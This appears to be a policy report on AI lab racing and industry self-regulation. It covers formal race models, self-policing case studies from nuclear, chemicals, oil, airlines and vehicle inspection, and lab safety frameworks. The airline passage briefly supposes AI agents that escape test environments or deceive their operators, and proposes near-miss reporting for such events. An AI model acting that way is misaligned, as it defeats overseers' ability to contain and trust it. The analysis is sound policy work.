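If each firm can see the other's progress immediately, the threat of racing forever keeps both firms pacing, as long as both prefer joint pacing to joint racing and the risk never rises above the upper level. Neither firm can make a one-off profit by breaking ranks, because its rival would react before it could build a lead. If models stay hidden until deployment, a firm can make that profit, and the longer a model stays hidden, the larger the profit is. Fudenberg and Koh therefore see a use for outside evaluators inside the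 labs, who could report on models before their release.

### How much competition adds to the danger

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) uses a more detailed model, which treats the business a lab takes from its rivals separately from the risk all labs share. The model covers a "takeoff period", which begins when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab chooses how much of its computing power to use to make its AI more capable. Going faster improves a lab's chance of winning a commercial prize but leaves less time for safety research. A catastrophe at any lab wipes out what every lab stood to gain.

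In Gan's model, three racing labs get through this period in 18 months, with a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe. If one rule set the same pace for all three to maximise their joint profit, they would take 69 months, with a 6 per cent chance of catastrophe. Gan took both figures for the race as inputs from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, so the results describe what follows from that scenario and are not a forecast.

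Gan then removes one cause of the race at a time. If speed no longer affects who wins the prize, the risk of catastrophe falls from 75 to 12 per cent, which is 91 per cent of the improvement that the common rule would bring. But if each lab first has to count all the danger its own research creates, the risk falls to 33 per cent, and removing the contest for the prize afterwards accounts for only 39 per cent of the improvement. The contest's average share over the two orders is 65 per cent. If the initial risk is 25 per cent instead of 75, that average falls to 44 per cent, so free-riding matters more than the contest.

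Competition and free-riding reinforce each other, so the order matters a great deal. A lab that counts only a third of the danger it creates will take a given risk for a third of the commercial incentive. Gan's figures also depend partly on how the model was set up. Nobody has measured how much arriving early affects the prize, so Gan chose the value that makes racing labs devote half their computing power to research. This attributes to competition whatever part of that half the other motives don't explain.

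One lab's restraint achieves little in this model. If one of the three slows to the pace of the common rule, its rivals cut the share of computing they use for research from 50 to 35 per cent. The risk falls to 57 per cent, a drop about a quarter as large as a rule for all three would bring. A voluntary pledge would not last, because each lab would gain by speeding up again. Gan draws the same conclusion about the White House accord of September 2026, which sets no penalties and no limit on speed.

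Even a rule that made every lab spend more on safety would partly backfire. When Gan raises the share of computing devoted to safety from 5 to 25 per cent, the labs respond by racing faster, and the risk falls only to about 54 per cent. An industry body that checked safety spending but not release dates might also reduce the risk less than hoped.

More competitors tend to make matters worse. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), the oldest formal model of an AI race, has n teams that each choose a level of safety s between 0 and 1. A team's score is its capability, a random number between 0 and μ, minus its safety. The team with the highest score builds the first powerful AI, which succeeds with probability equal to the team's chosen s and otherwise causes a disaster for everyone. Enmity, e, measures how much a team minds losing to a rival, from 0 if it doesn't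 care who wins to 1 if it finds a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose no team knows how capable anyone is, including itself. If a team reduces its safety by a small amount, its chance of winning rises by that amount divided by μ, and winning instead of losing is worth s × e to it. The cost is a greater chance of disaster in the 1/n of cases in which it would have won anyway. Setting the gain equal to the cost gives

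s = μ / (e × n)

up to a maximum of 1. With μ = 1 and the greatest enmity, two teams choose a safety level of 0.5 and five teams choose 0.2, so the chance of disaster rises from 50 to 80 per cent. If enmity is halved, two teams choose complete safety. Enmity plays roughly the part of business taken from rivals, and both results depend on a single winner taking the main prize.

In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) model firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety. They find that above a critical number of firms, the firms race even though reaching the goal has a negative expected value for them. They also show that splitting the same resources among more firms shifts resources from safety to speed. In Gan's model, each new lab brings its own computing power, and the total danger still rises in the cases Gan calculated.

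The models differ on whether openness helps. Armstrong and colleagues find that teams are safest when they know nothing about anyone's capability. With two teams, μ = 1 and the greatest enmity, the chance of disaster rises from 50 to 67 per cent when all capabilities become public, because a leader with a close rival skimps on safety. Fudenberg and Koh find that openness usually helps. The difference is that Armstrong's teams choose once and can't respond to each other, while Fudenberg and Koh's firms can see a rival speed up and retaliate. A body that polices labs would do better to report whether each lab follows the rules than to publish how close each is to a breakthrough.

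### Honest mistakes

Labs could deploy too readily even if none of them wanted to beat the others, because the lab that most underestimates a risk is the most likely to take it. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) named this problem the unilateralist's curse in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*. Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, begins by comparing the problem to an auction, where the winner is often the bidder who most overestimated what the item was worth.

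Suppose the five labs care only about the industry's total profit. They should then withhold the agent in the example, because its true risk is 2 per cent. But each lab has to estimate the risk, and each has a 10 per cent chance of wrongly concluding that the agent is safe enough. If their errors are independent, there is a 41 per cent chance that at least one lab deploys it.

Bostrom and colleagues propose a principle of conformity, which would discourage people from acting alone in such cases. Labs could apply it by voting. If deployment required three of the five labs to agree, the chance of wrongly deploying would fall from 41 per cent to just under 1 per cent. Requiring all five to agree would lower it further, but would also block many safe agents. If each lab had a 10 per cent chance of rejecting a safe agent, at least one would veto it 41 per cent of the time.

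Votes help much less if the labs make the same mistakes, as they may if they rely on the same tests. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* also criticizes the principle, pointing out that Bostrom and colleagues concede that history does not clearly support it. People who ignored the consensus have often turned out to be right. That is a better argument for acting alone when others can undo the result than for releasing an agent that might cause irreversible harm.

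Pooling judgements would be enough if labs wanted to do what was best for the industry and went wrong only through honest mistakes, but it would not necessarily stop the race. The profit-seeking lab in the worked example knows the risk is 2 per cent and deploys anyway, so better information would not change its decision.

### When an accident could kill everyone

If an accident caused human extinction, the lab responsible and its rivals would all lose everything, so D would be zero and R would be the whole value of each lab. From a company's point of view, the loss can't be larger than that, just as a lawsuit can't cost it more than it owns.

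A lab worth $1 trillion would expect to lose $20 billion from a 2 per cent risk of extinction, so it would give up the $3 billion and withhold the agent. A lab worth $50 billion would expect to lose only $1 billion, so it would deploy. Even the richer lab would deploy if the risk were below 0.3 per cent, a risk hardly anyone else would accept for $3 billion. The shared loss can make a large company careful about its own survival but still far too careless about everyone else's. A sanction would also have to come before the accident, because nobody would be left to impose it afterwards.

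These calculations assume that the lab cares only about money. Its executives and staff would die too, and most of them presumably care about other people. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* describes the purely profit-seeking company as a worst case, and warns that treating companies as if they cared only about profit can be self-fulfilling.

A lab may still deploy despite the danger to its own survival if its rivals deploy anyway. If four rivals have released agents with the same fatal flaw, a fifth agent adds nothing to the chance of extinction, so even the trillion-dollar lab would deploy at any level of risk.

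*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk (2025)* reaches a similarly bleak result for a winner-takes-all race. A company that waits would still die from a rival's mistakes, so waiting doesn't protect it as it usually would, and the players race however large the catastrophe is. The result depends on the prize as much as on the danger, because a player that would lose everything by coming second has nothing to protect by holding back.

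*Are we Doomed to an AI Race? (2026)* models a race between two countries in which the winner's advantage is W. A country that wins safely gets 1, and one that loses safely gets 1 − W. A country that races has an 85 per cent chance of avoiding catastrophe if it wins. If two evenly matched countries both hold back, each can expect 1 − W/2, while even a certain victory by racing is worth only 0.85. Racing is therefore the worse choice if W is below 0.3.

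For AI labs, the gain from going first (W) seems modest as long as leads stay short. It would be much larger if the first lab to automate its research could gain a lead that others could never close. Labs that believe this will happen have a reason to race now, even if they are wrong.

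## Self-policing in industries whose companies compete

The evidence does not clearly support either of two predictions that follow from the idea that competition defeats self-policing. The first is that nuclear plants would become less safe, or their owners less committed to INPO, once those owners lost their monopolies. The second is that self-policing would have few successes in industries whose companies have always competed for customers.

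### Nuclear plants after electricity markets opened

From the late 1990s, many American states opened power generation to competition, and utilities sold almost half of the country's 103 nuclear reactors to independent companies. A utility could usually charge its customers for safety equipment such as a back-up pump. The new owners sold electricity at the wholesale market price, so money they spent on safety came out of their profits unless it also kept the reactor running.

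The NRC was concerned enough to sponsor a study. Bier, Joosten and colleagues examined airlines, railways and British nuclear power for evidence of how American plants would fare. According to edie's *New report reveals energy deregulation will not necessarily cause nuclear danger*, they concluded that it was too soon to know.

The new owners got more electricity out of their reactors. Davis and Wolfram (2012), in *Deregulation, Consolidation, and Efficiency*, linked the sales and the mergers that accompanied them to a 10 per cent rise in operating performance, worth $2.5 billion a year, or around $50 million for each reactor sold. Karney (2019), in *Electricity Market Deregulation and Environmental Regulation*, still found the effect of the sales after adding more years of data.

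Most of the gain came from shorter shutdowns, which could be a bad sign because plants do much of their inspection work while the reactor is off. A 1,000-megawatt reactor that sells power at $50 a megawatt-hour loses $1.2 million in revenue each day it is idle, so an owner might rush inspections.

*Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety* (Hausman, 2014) tested whether safety suffered at nuclear plants that utilities sold. It used difference-in-differences, which compares the change at the sold plants with the change over the same years at plants that utilities kept. If unsafe events fell from ten a year to five at the sold plants and from ten to eight at the others, the method would attribute a fall of three a year to the sales. The comparison removes the effect of changes that applied to every plant, such as a new NRC rule.

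The sold plants' safety record was, if anything, better. Hausman found fewer unplanned changes in power that pointed to a malfunction, fewer fires, fewer serious enforcement actions by the regulator, and lower radiation exposure among workers. Her explanation is that when a fault shuts a reactor, a competitive owner loses profits and must also pay for repairs, while a utility whose customers cover its costs has less reason to avoid such faults.

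The improvement may not be real. Lei and Tsai (2019), in *Market deregulation and nuclear safety*, corrected what they saw as problems in this research's data and method, and found a much smaller effect on emergency shutdowns. The effect was no longer statistically significant when they left out 2008 and 2009, so it could easily be luck. Hausman (2019) replied to their criticisms in *Comment*. Even Lei and Tsai found no sign that the sales made plants less safe, though a modest decline in safety could go unnoticed because these events are so rare.

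Hausman also acknowledges that nobody can measure the risk of a meltdown directly, so she had to assume that plants with fewer small failures are also less likely to have a large one. The data are therefore most reassuring about faults that soon cost a profit-seeking owner money, and less so about slow corrosion like that at Davis-Besse.

The sales also created little rivalry. Reactors are cheap to run once built, so their owners could generally sell all the power they produced. An owner that kept its reactor shut for an extra week of inspections lost a week of revenue, but it didn't permanently lose customers to rivals. In the previous section's model, the sales removed a utility's protection from costs without creating much business to take from rivals. They are good evidence that a company can stay safe without a commission to guarantee its revenue, but they provide little evidence about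 companies that race each other to market.

Mergers may also have helped the nuclear industry police itself. Davis and Wolfram report that the three largest companies came to control a third of the country's nuclear capacity, or about a ninth each. A company that size bears roughly a ninth of any damage to the whole industry, so it has less to gain from free-riding than a utility with a single plant.

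The new owners stayed in INPO. Camacho reports that every American utility with a nuclear plant is still a member. They had little choice, given what their insurer and the NRC expected of them. Hausman thinks her result depends on a regulator that can close an unsafe plant. She also warns that it may not hold for a plant about to shut for good, because its owner has no future profits to protect.

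### The reactor start-ups of 2026

A newer group of nuclear companies competes much more like AI labs do. They are young and need investors, and many want to sell small reactors to the same customers, including data centres. Of the nine in the Department of Energy's pilot programme, only Natura Resources was in INPO's supplier programme in April 2026.

Competition is one possible reason. Scott Morris, a former NRC official, told Camacho that these companies will question anything that doesn't contribute directly to their profits. The companies also had a deadline, because President Trump had ordered the department to approve at least three new reactors that would reach criticality, the point at which a chain reaction sustains itself, by 4 July 2026.

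But companies that had joined INPO's supplier programme also compete. Its eleven members in April included Westinghouse, GE Vernova Hitachi and Rolls-Royce SMR, which all want to sell reactors. Rivalry alone therefore doesn't explain why other companies stayed out.

Inexperience explains more. Morris said newcomers tend to regard INPO as red tape because they haven't seen it make plants more reliable. The established manufacturers have spent decades selling to utilities that belong to INPO, and probably know what those customers expect. Yet a company can evidently see INPO's value before it has run a reactor, since TerraPower, X-energy and NuScale had joined although none had a commercial plant in operation.

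The third explanation is that many of the companies had only designs on paper, so INPO had nothing to inspect. This became less convincing over the summer. The Department of Energy (2026) announced on 6 July that a fourth new reactor had reached criticality. According to POWER's *Aalo Atomics’ Test Reactor Reaches Criticality at INL* (2026), Antares Nuclear reached criticality on 4 June, Valar Atomics on 18 June, Deployable Energy on 30 June and Aalo Atomics on 4 July. Deployable came through a separate federal scheme, and the other three were in the pilot programme. None of the four companies was on INPO's list in April.

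The nuclear reactor company Aalo went from breaking ground to a chain reaction in under eight months. Rigzone's *4 US Advanced Nuclear Reactors Successfully Demonstrated, DOE Says* (2026) quotes the company's statement that it had "stood up our own safety programs". These programs may be excellent, but no other company can enforce them.

These first tests posed little danger because all four were zero-power demonstrations, in which the reactor produces almost no heat for a cooling system to remove. Higher-power operation will be a better test of whether the companies want INPO's help. POWER's *Valar Atomic’s Ward 250 Becomes Second Reactor to Go Critical* (2026) reports that Valar had begun raising its reactor's power, and Aalo plans to run a data centre from its second reactor in 2027.

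The start-ups were also under less pressure than the utilities to join INPO. They built their test reactors without an NRC licence, under authorisation from the Department of Energy, which required Valar to pass safety reviews. Aalo's adviser said one reason to wait was that the company wanted to know how the NRC would oversee small commercial reactors before it committed to INPO's framework. Insurers may persuade some start-ups to join, since they consult INPO's practices when deciding whether to cover a reactor and at what price. Oklo, which has Sam Altman's support, said in April that it hoped to join within the year.

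This case suggests that competition makes companies reluctant to join, and that the utilities would have been reluctant too without an insurer and a regulator behind INPO. But the evidence comes from nine companies, two of which didn't answer Camacho's questions.

### Chemicals

Responsible Care is a better test because the chemical companies already had factories, customers and rivals when they set it up. Between 1980 and 1990 the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the chemical industry fell from 30 to 14 per cent, and industry polls showed that most people didn't distinguish one company from another.

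The programme required members of the industry's trade association to accept ten principles and six codes containing more than 100 management practices. The codes specified procedures rather than results, so a company had to reduce its waste, for example, but could decide by how much. Each company graded its own progress and submitted a report signed by its chief executive. One of the association's board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel a company that persistently ignored the codes, but by 2000 it had never done so.

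King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, measured what this achieved. American factories must report how much of each toxic chemical they release, and King and Lenox followed 3,606 chemical plants from 1987 to 1996. A pound of arsenic does far more harm than a pound of rubbing alcohol, so they weighted the releases:

plant's emissions = sum of (pounds of each chemical × its toxicity weight)

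Each chemical's weight was based on the smallest spill that a company must report to the government. This threshold is one pound for the most toxic chemicals and 5,000 pounds for rubbing alcohol, so a pound of the former counts 5,000 times as much. The study then compared each plant's emissions with those expected of a plant of its size in its branch of the industry.

About 130 companies in the sample were members in 1990, and 160 by 1996. Members were dirtier than similar companies that hadn't joined. They were also larger, better known and more dependent on chemicals, which fits the theory of shared reputation, because such companies have the most to lose when the industry's reputation suffers.

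Joining the programme did not make companies cut their emissions faster. In the simpler comparisons, members cut emissions more slowly than non-members. When King and Lenox controlled for permanent differences between companies, the gap was no longer statistically significant, so they are more confident that the programme didn't help than that it did harm. Emissions across the industry fell by nearly half during the period, and they fell faster after 1990, but the acceleration came from companies outside the programme.

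King and Lenox suspect that companies with poor plants used membership to deflect criticism, because outsiders couldn't tell whether the programme had changed anything. A more innocent possibility is that members reported their emissions more carefully than other companies did, which would make them look dirtier. The programme might also have had benefits that emissions data miss, for example in accidents or in how members dealt with suppliers.

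Later research supports both their result and that last caution. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does Industry Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, studied plants from 1988 to 2001 and tried to correct for differences between companies that chose to join and those that didn't. They estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by about 16 per cent. But when they looked at accidents over the same years, they found that membership reduced them by roughly two-thirds.

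If both results are right, the members policed what threatened them all. An explosion makes the news and damages every chemical company, while routine emissions mostly bother the people who live nearby. AI labs might similarly work together to prevent spectacular failures while neglecting harm that few people notice. The accident result is the less reliable of the two, because accidents are rare and a few of them can change the estimate.

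The association responded to its critics. In 2002 its representative Terry Yosie told the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002) that it had replaced the old codes with a modern management system and added a compulsory security programme checked by third parties. Members later had to let outside auditors certify their management systems as well. Basta, writing in the trade magazine *Chemical Processing*, called the compulsory auditing remarkable and noted that other industries' measures seemed to be voluntary. King credits his research with Lenox with a direct role in the reforms, citing a federal report, in the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*

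Certification made it harder to join in name only, because an auditor must now confirm that a company has a system for controlling its waste. But the audit doesn't establish that the plant pollutes less, and a company can follow every procedure while setting itself easy targets. Both emissions studies end before certification took effect, so they provide no evidence on whether it reduced pollution.

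King and Lenox contrasted the programme with INPO, which the NRC backed. INPO had twice shown the NRC its own assessment of a plant, and one of these disclosures led to a shutdown. King and Lenox concluded that penalties probably have to come from informed outsiders, because companies may use penalties against their rivals and antitrust law often restricts such penalties.

### Offshore oil

An accident at one oil company can also hurt its rivals. In April 2010, an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon rig killed eleven workers, and BP's well leaked into the Gulf of Mexico for almost three months. In response, the government suspended deepwater drilling there for about five months, for BP's competitors as well as BP.

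At first, the other large oil companies tried to distance themselves from BP. At a congressional hearing that June, their heads testified that they would have drilled the well differently. But their plans for dealing with a spill were close copies of BP's, and some contained the same provisions for protecting walruses, which don't live in the Gulf.

In *Changing Business as Usual*, the national commission on the spill wanted the industry to set up a safety institute modelled on INPO, but recognised that the comparison had limits. Reactors resemble each other, whereas offshore companies range from global producers to small contractors and use many different designs. They also guard their technology, and would have reason to hide a well plan from an engineer on loan from a competitor because the plan can reveal what they know about an oil field. Companies also worried that antitrust law might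 treat close cooperation as collusion.

The commission did not think these obstacles were decisive. A company could share how it tests the cement in a well without revealing how it interprets its seismic surveys, which may be a trade secret. Rivals were also used to working together, since several companies often share the cost of a well. In July 2010 ExxonMobil, Chevron, ConocoPhillips and Shell announced they would jointly build a $1 billion system for capping a runaway well. An AI lab could similarly share how it tests whether an agent obeys instructions without revealing how it trains the agent, although a good safety test can also reveal what the agent is able to do.

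The industry created a weaker body than the commission had in mind. The American Petroleum Institute, the industry's main trade association, launched the Center for Offshore Safety in 2011. The commission had wanted the new institute to be separate from the association, because the association lobbies against regulation. The Center helps members manage safety better, collects data on incidents and sets standards for the outside auditors who check members' safety systems. It lacks the leverage that INPO has over its members through insurance.

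The government provided some of the enforcement that the Center lacked. A 2013 federal rule required offshore operators to use accredited auditors, and the regulator approved the Center to accredit those auditors. An operator that wants to drill therefore can't ignore the audits, even if it has a low opinion of the Center.

The effect of this is hard to judge, because spills on that scale are so rare that a decade without one proves little, and because the government also rewrote its rules on wells and reorganised the agency that enforces them. The case still shows that a large shared loss can push fierce rivals to cooperate within months, although they stopped well short of giving a common body the power to punish them.

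### Airlines

Airlines tell each other about mistakes that could have killed people, even though they compete directly. Two airlines may fly the same route an hour apart, and passengers can compare their fares in seconds.

Airlines in the United States share safety data through a programme that the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the aviation regulator, launched in 2007. They contribute data from flight recorders and confidential reports from pilots. MITRE, a non-profit research organisation, holds the data and removes the names. An airline can compare its own record with the industry average but can't look up a competitor's. If pilots at several companies keep descending too steeply towards one airport, analysts can spot the pattern before it causes a crash.

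Airlines share safety information because they risk little by doing so. The FAA generally agrees not to punish a company for errors it reports voluntarily, and federal rules protect the reports from public release. A warning about a confusing runway also gives competitors no commercial advantage. Airlines rarely advertise that they are safer than their rivals, perhaps because it would remind passengers of the risk of a crash.

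In the late 1990s airlines, manufacturers, unions and the government formed a joint team to cut the risk of dying on an American commercial flight by 80 per cent in ten years. The FAA puts the reduction by 2008 at 83 per cent. Cooperation doesn't account for all of the reduction, because cockpit warning systems, engines and training also improved over those years.

Self-policing requires someone to check compliance and penalise violations, which pooling data does not involve. The airlines' trade association, IATA, comes closer. It has run a safety audit since 2003. Outside firms carry out the audit, and airlines must pass it to remain members. A company that fails also risks losing partners, because airlines often check the audit before agreeing to sell seats on each other's flights. These direct competitors have accepted a real sanction, though each also needs a licence from a government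 that can ground its planes.

Sharing safety data prevents accidents only if someone acts on the data. In January 2025 a US Army helicopter and a passenger jet collided near Reagan National Airport in Washington, killing 67 people. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents, found 85 dangerously close encounters between helicopters and airliners near the airport in records from roughly the previous three years. The Federal Aviation Administration had access to those records but had not moved the helicopter route.

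AI labs could copy the airlines' arrangement for reporting near misses. A neutral organisation could collect reports of agents that escaped a test environment or deceived their operators, remove the names, and warn every lab about any pattern it found. But airlines have two advantages over the labs. Crashes kill an airline's own customers, which gives it a commercial reason to prevent them. And a report of a steep descent contains no trade secrets, while a detailed account of how an agent escaped may reveal to competitors how capable the agent is and how the lab trained it.

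### Vehicle inspection

Customers in these industries are at worst indifferent to safety and sometimes mildly in favour of it, but in vehicle inspection they often want the inspector to be careless. New York State requires cars to pass an emissions test and licenses private garages to do the testing. A driver whose car fails has to pay for repairs, so a lenient garage saves some customers money but leaves everyone breathing dirtier air.

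Bennett, Pierce and colleagues (2013), in *Customer-Driven Misconduct*, examined all 28 million computer-based car tests that 11,423 New York garages carried out from 2007 to 2010. The state fixed the price, at about $27 around New York City and $11 elsewhere, so garages could compete by passing more cars but not by charging less. Failing a test made owners 11 per cent less likely to return the next year, and a loyal customer could be worth thousands of dollars in repairs.

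Bennett and colleagues found that each additional competitor within a fifth of a mile raised a garage's pass rate by about 0.09 percentage points, after allowing for the car's model, age and mileage and for the neighbourhood. Only 7 per cent of cars failed, so a garage with one more rival passed roughly one in every 80 cars that would otherwise have failed. The effect continued to increase up to the sixth competitor.

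Bennett and colleagues checked whether something else about crowded areas explained the leniency by looking at 442 garages that tested only the vehicles of their own organisation, such as a police department or a university. These garages had no customers to lose, and they did not become more lenient when other garages were nearby. Competition also had little effect on tests of luxury cars, whose owners seldom switched garages, and more effect on tests of cars whose results were easier to fake. Together, these results are strong evidence that fear of losing customers caused the leniency.

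New garages responded most strongly to competition. They had few customers and a high chance of failing, and leniency was a way to enter the market. This is the clearest evidence from any of these industries for Trout's worry about start-ups, though a garage has much less at stake than a lab.

The state tried to stop the cheating. In 2010 it conducted almost 7,000 audits, some of them undercover, revoked 66 licences and suspended 109. Those penalties affected about 1.5 per cent of all garages, so a garage owner could reasonably judge that a loyal customer was worth the risk of being punished.

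Carmakers have cheated on emissions too. Kellogg Insight's *What Volkswagen's Emissions Scandal Can Teach Us about Why Companies Cheat* describes research that compared cars' on-road emissions with the official standards and linked more cheating to fiercer competition.

The study of New York's garages is relevant to AI because labs may ask outside evaluators to judge whether an agent is safe to release. If a lab chooses and pays its evaluator, and can go to another one next time, the evaluator is under the same pressure to please its customer as the garages were. An industry body could reduce that pressure by assigning evaluators to labs and paying them from a common fund. The study doesn't show a self-policing body failing, since the garages were not policing each other.

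### Comparing the cases

| Case | Do companies compete head to head? | Do customers notice safety? | Sanctions by an industry body | Government backstop | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear utilities with monopolies | No | Hardly | Strong, through insurance and peer pressure | Strong | Much better record, partly thanks to INPO |
| Nuclear plants after the sales | On the price of power | Hardly | As before | Strong | No measured decline in safety |
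| Reactor start-ups, 2026 | Yes | Too early to tell | None on companies that stay out | Department of Energy approval; NRC rules for small reactors unsettled | One of nine in INPO's supplier programme |
| Chemicals before certification | Yes | Hardly | Expulsion, never used by 2000 | Pollution law, not tied to the programme | No faster cuts in pollution; possibly fewer accidents |
| Offshore oil since 2011 | Yes, though often partners | Hardly | Weak | Compulsory audits | Unclear |
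| Airlines | Yes | Mostly after a crash | Loss of IATA membership | Strong | Large fall in deaths, with several causes |
| Vehicle inspection in New York | Yes | Many prefer leniency | No industry body | Audits, but few lost licences | More leniency where there are more rivals |

The level of competition does not explain which industries policed themselves successfully. Airlines compete hard and became much safer, while electric utilities failed to police their coal ash despite having little competition. Competition did the most damage in vehicle inspection, where customers directly rewarded careless inspections.

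Success correlates more closely with a strong government backstop. Nuclear power and aviation had regulators that could stop a company from operating, and both industries improved. The government did not enforce the codes of the chemical industry's programme, and members could ignore them with little consequence. New York could close a garage but seldom did, so legal power alone is evidently not enough.

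Self-policing has also tended to succeed where there are sanctions, but these are mostly the same industries, so it is hard to tell which of the two factors matters more. INPO's power over its members depends partly on the federal insurance rule. IATA's audit is voluntary, but the airlines that take it must already meet a government's requirements.

Customers' attention to safety is, on its own, a poor predictor of whether an industry becomes safer. Hardly anyone chooses an electricity supplier by its reactor safety, yet nuclear plants became safer. Customers' attention may matter more where regulators are weak, because little else then makes a company careful.

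These patterns could easily be coincidence, because the seven rows come from only five industries. If a coin toss decided whether each of the four factors was present in each industry, the chance that at least one factor would match success and failure perfectly in all five would be about 12 per cent. Real factors aren't independent, though, and the results are not all clear successes or failures. The studies also measured different things, such as a fall in plane crashes and a rise in the pass rate of old cars, which can't be compared on one scale.

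The industries that try self-policing are also unusual. Nash observes that trade associations imposed environmental codes in industries that the public thought lacked self-control or were inherently unsafe. A programme in such an industry starts with difficult members and frightened executives, so its record may be a poor guide to other industries. AI labs may soon be in the same position, if they aren't already.

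The combination most relevant to the AI labs is direct competitors, a body with real power to punish them, and no strong regulator behind that body. No industry in the table had all three. The chemical companies came closest, but no body had real power to punish them until outside auditors arrived, and there were well over a hundred companies. A dozen labs might find it easier to watch each other, and these cases don't rule that out.

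## How AI labs have treated doubtful systems under competition

Frontier labs wrote allowances for their rivals into their safety rules before they had a system dangerous enough to test those rules. In 2026 they began to have serious doubts about real systems, and several labs held one back.

### Safety rules that depend on rivals

Anthropic published the first policy of this kind in September 2023, promising to pause development if a model was about to become more dangerous than its safeguards could handle. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, point out that a footnote contained an exception. The first version let Anthropic loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version made this much easier by allowing it if another developer was about to pass one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without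 equivalent safeguards.

OpenAI adopted a similar exception in its April 2025 *Preparedness Framework*, which covers AI that could help people make biological or chemical weapons, carry out cyberattacks, or speed up AI research. A model that reaches the "High" level in any of these areas needs safeguards before release, and a "Critical" model also needs them during development. But if a rival releases a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own. It must first confirm what the rival has done and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and stay more protective than the rival.

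OpenAI argues that a rival's unsafe system would raise the danger to the world whatever OpenAI did, so its own safeguards would achieve less. In the simple model discussed earlier, this excuse for racing was weak when each agent had a low chance of causing an accident. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause.

The conditions prevent OpenAI from becoming the least careful lab, but they still tie its standards to that lab's. Suppose three labs have safeguards worth 10 points and a fourth releases a comparable system with safeguards worth 4. Under a clause like OpenAI's, the other three could all lower theirs to 5. Each could honestly conclude that its own change added little risk, even if the three changes together added a lot.

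The Decoder also noted 2025 reports that OpenAI had sharply shortened its safety reviews since GPT-4. Thomas blames competition. The framework says OpenAI relies more on quick, automated tests because it can now improve its models more often and with less training. Both explanations can be true, since a lab needs quick tests mainly if it wants to release quickly.

### Why Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause

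In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote its policy and dropped the pledge. The new *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company will do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic argued that if careful labs paused alone, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful labs would lose their ability to do safety research. Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Slashdot.

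Anthropic acknowledged that this situation had not yet arisen. It dropped the pledge because it expected competition to make a pause damaging, not because a particular rival had just forced it to.

Anthropic also had reasons other than competition for changing its policy. In its announcement, Anthropic (2026) said that it often couldn't tell whether a model had crossed a threshold. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, but this didn't prove they could help someone make a weapon, and by the time slower laboratory studies finished, more powerful models had appeared. The announcement also cited a report that the strongest security standard, meant to stop the most capable governments from stealing a model, was "currently not possible". Even a lab with no competitors would have had trouble with these parts of the old policy, so Thomas goes too far when he writes that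 the competitive structure left Anthropic no choice.

The new policy still commits Anthropic to delay in two situations. Both involve "highly capable" models, roughly those that could automate or greatly accelerate the work of top research teams. If Anthropic has a clear lead, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that the risk of catastrophe is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead. If every rival with such a model can make a strong safety argument, Anthropic will delay until its own precautions are at least as good.

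The first commitment lasts only as long as Anthropic has the lead, and recent leading models have kept the lead for a median of about seven weeks. The second applies only if every relevant rival makes a convincing case, so one careless rival is enough to release Anthropic from it. If there were five such rivals, each with an independent 90 per cent chance of making a convincing case, the chance that all five would do so is only 59 per cent.

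Williams and Freund at first disliked the change because, under the old pledge, releasing a dangerous model would have damaged Anthropic's reputation more, and a pause would have been a credible warning to governments. They also feared that other companies would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own promises. But they had never thought Anthropic likely to pause, and they came to prefer an honest policy to a promise it wouldn't keep. They noted that Anthropic had not lowered any of its existing safeguards. Thezvi was harsher in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, writing that the commitments Anthropic had abandoned included a promise not to go ahead when doing so would be dangerous.

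Safety policies have spread between rivals. Eleven other companies adopted frameworks like Anthropic's after 2023, and OpenAI noted in 2025 that two of its new safety reports paralleled Anthropic's. Exceptions to these policies may spread the same way. OpenAI added its competitor clause six months after Anthropic broadened its own, though this doesn't prove that OpenAI copied Anthropic.

### Claude Mythos and the pauses in August

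Anthropic began holding back its most capable model in the same month it dropped its pledge. Tech Trenches, a blog critical of the company, reports in *Same Song, New Ticker* that Amodei wrote in October that Anthropic had held Mythos back from February to June. He thought the company had probably lost "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" as a result. Some outsiders still had access, including METR, which tested an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in March.

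The concern was at least partly about misuse. Anthropic said in its June system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers.

Rivals may have caught up with Anthropic's June models within about two months of its system card. On 12 August SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company, released Grok 4.6 and claimed that it was as intelligent as Claude Fable 5, according to 9to5Mac's *SpaceXAI releases Grok 4.6, claiming GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5-level intelligence* (2026). However, a company's claim about its own product is weak evidence.

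The delay evidently didn't seriously harm Anthropic, whose revenue had far exceeded the company's projection by the end of July. Revenue might have grown even faster if Mythos had been on sale from February. Amodei also has a reason to emphasise how much his company gave up, and nobody can observe the lead it would have had without the delay.

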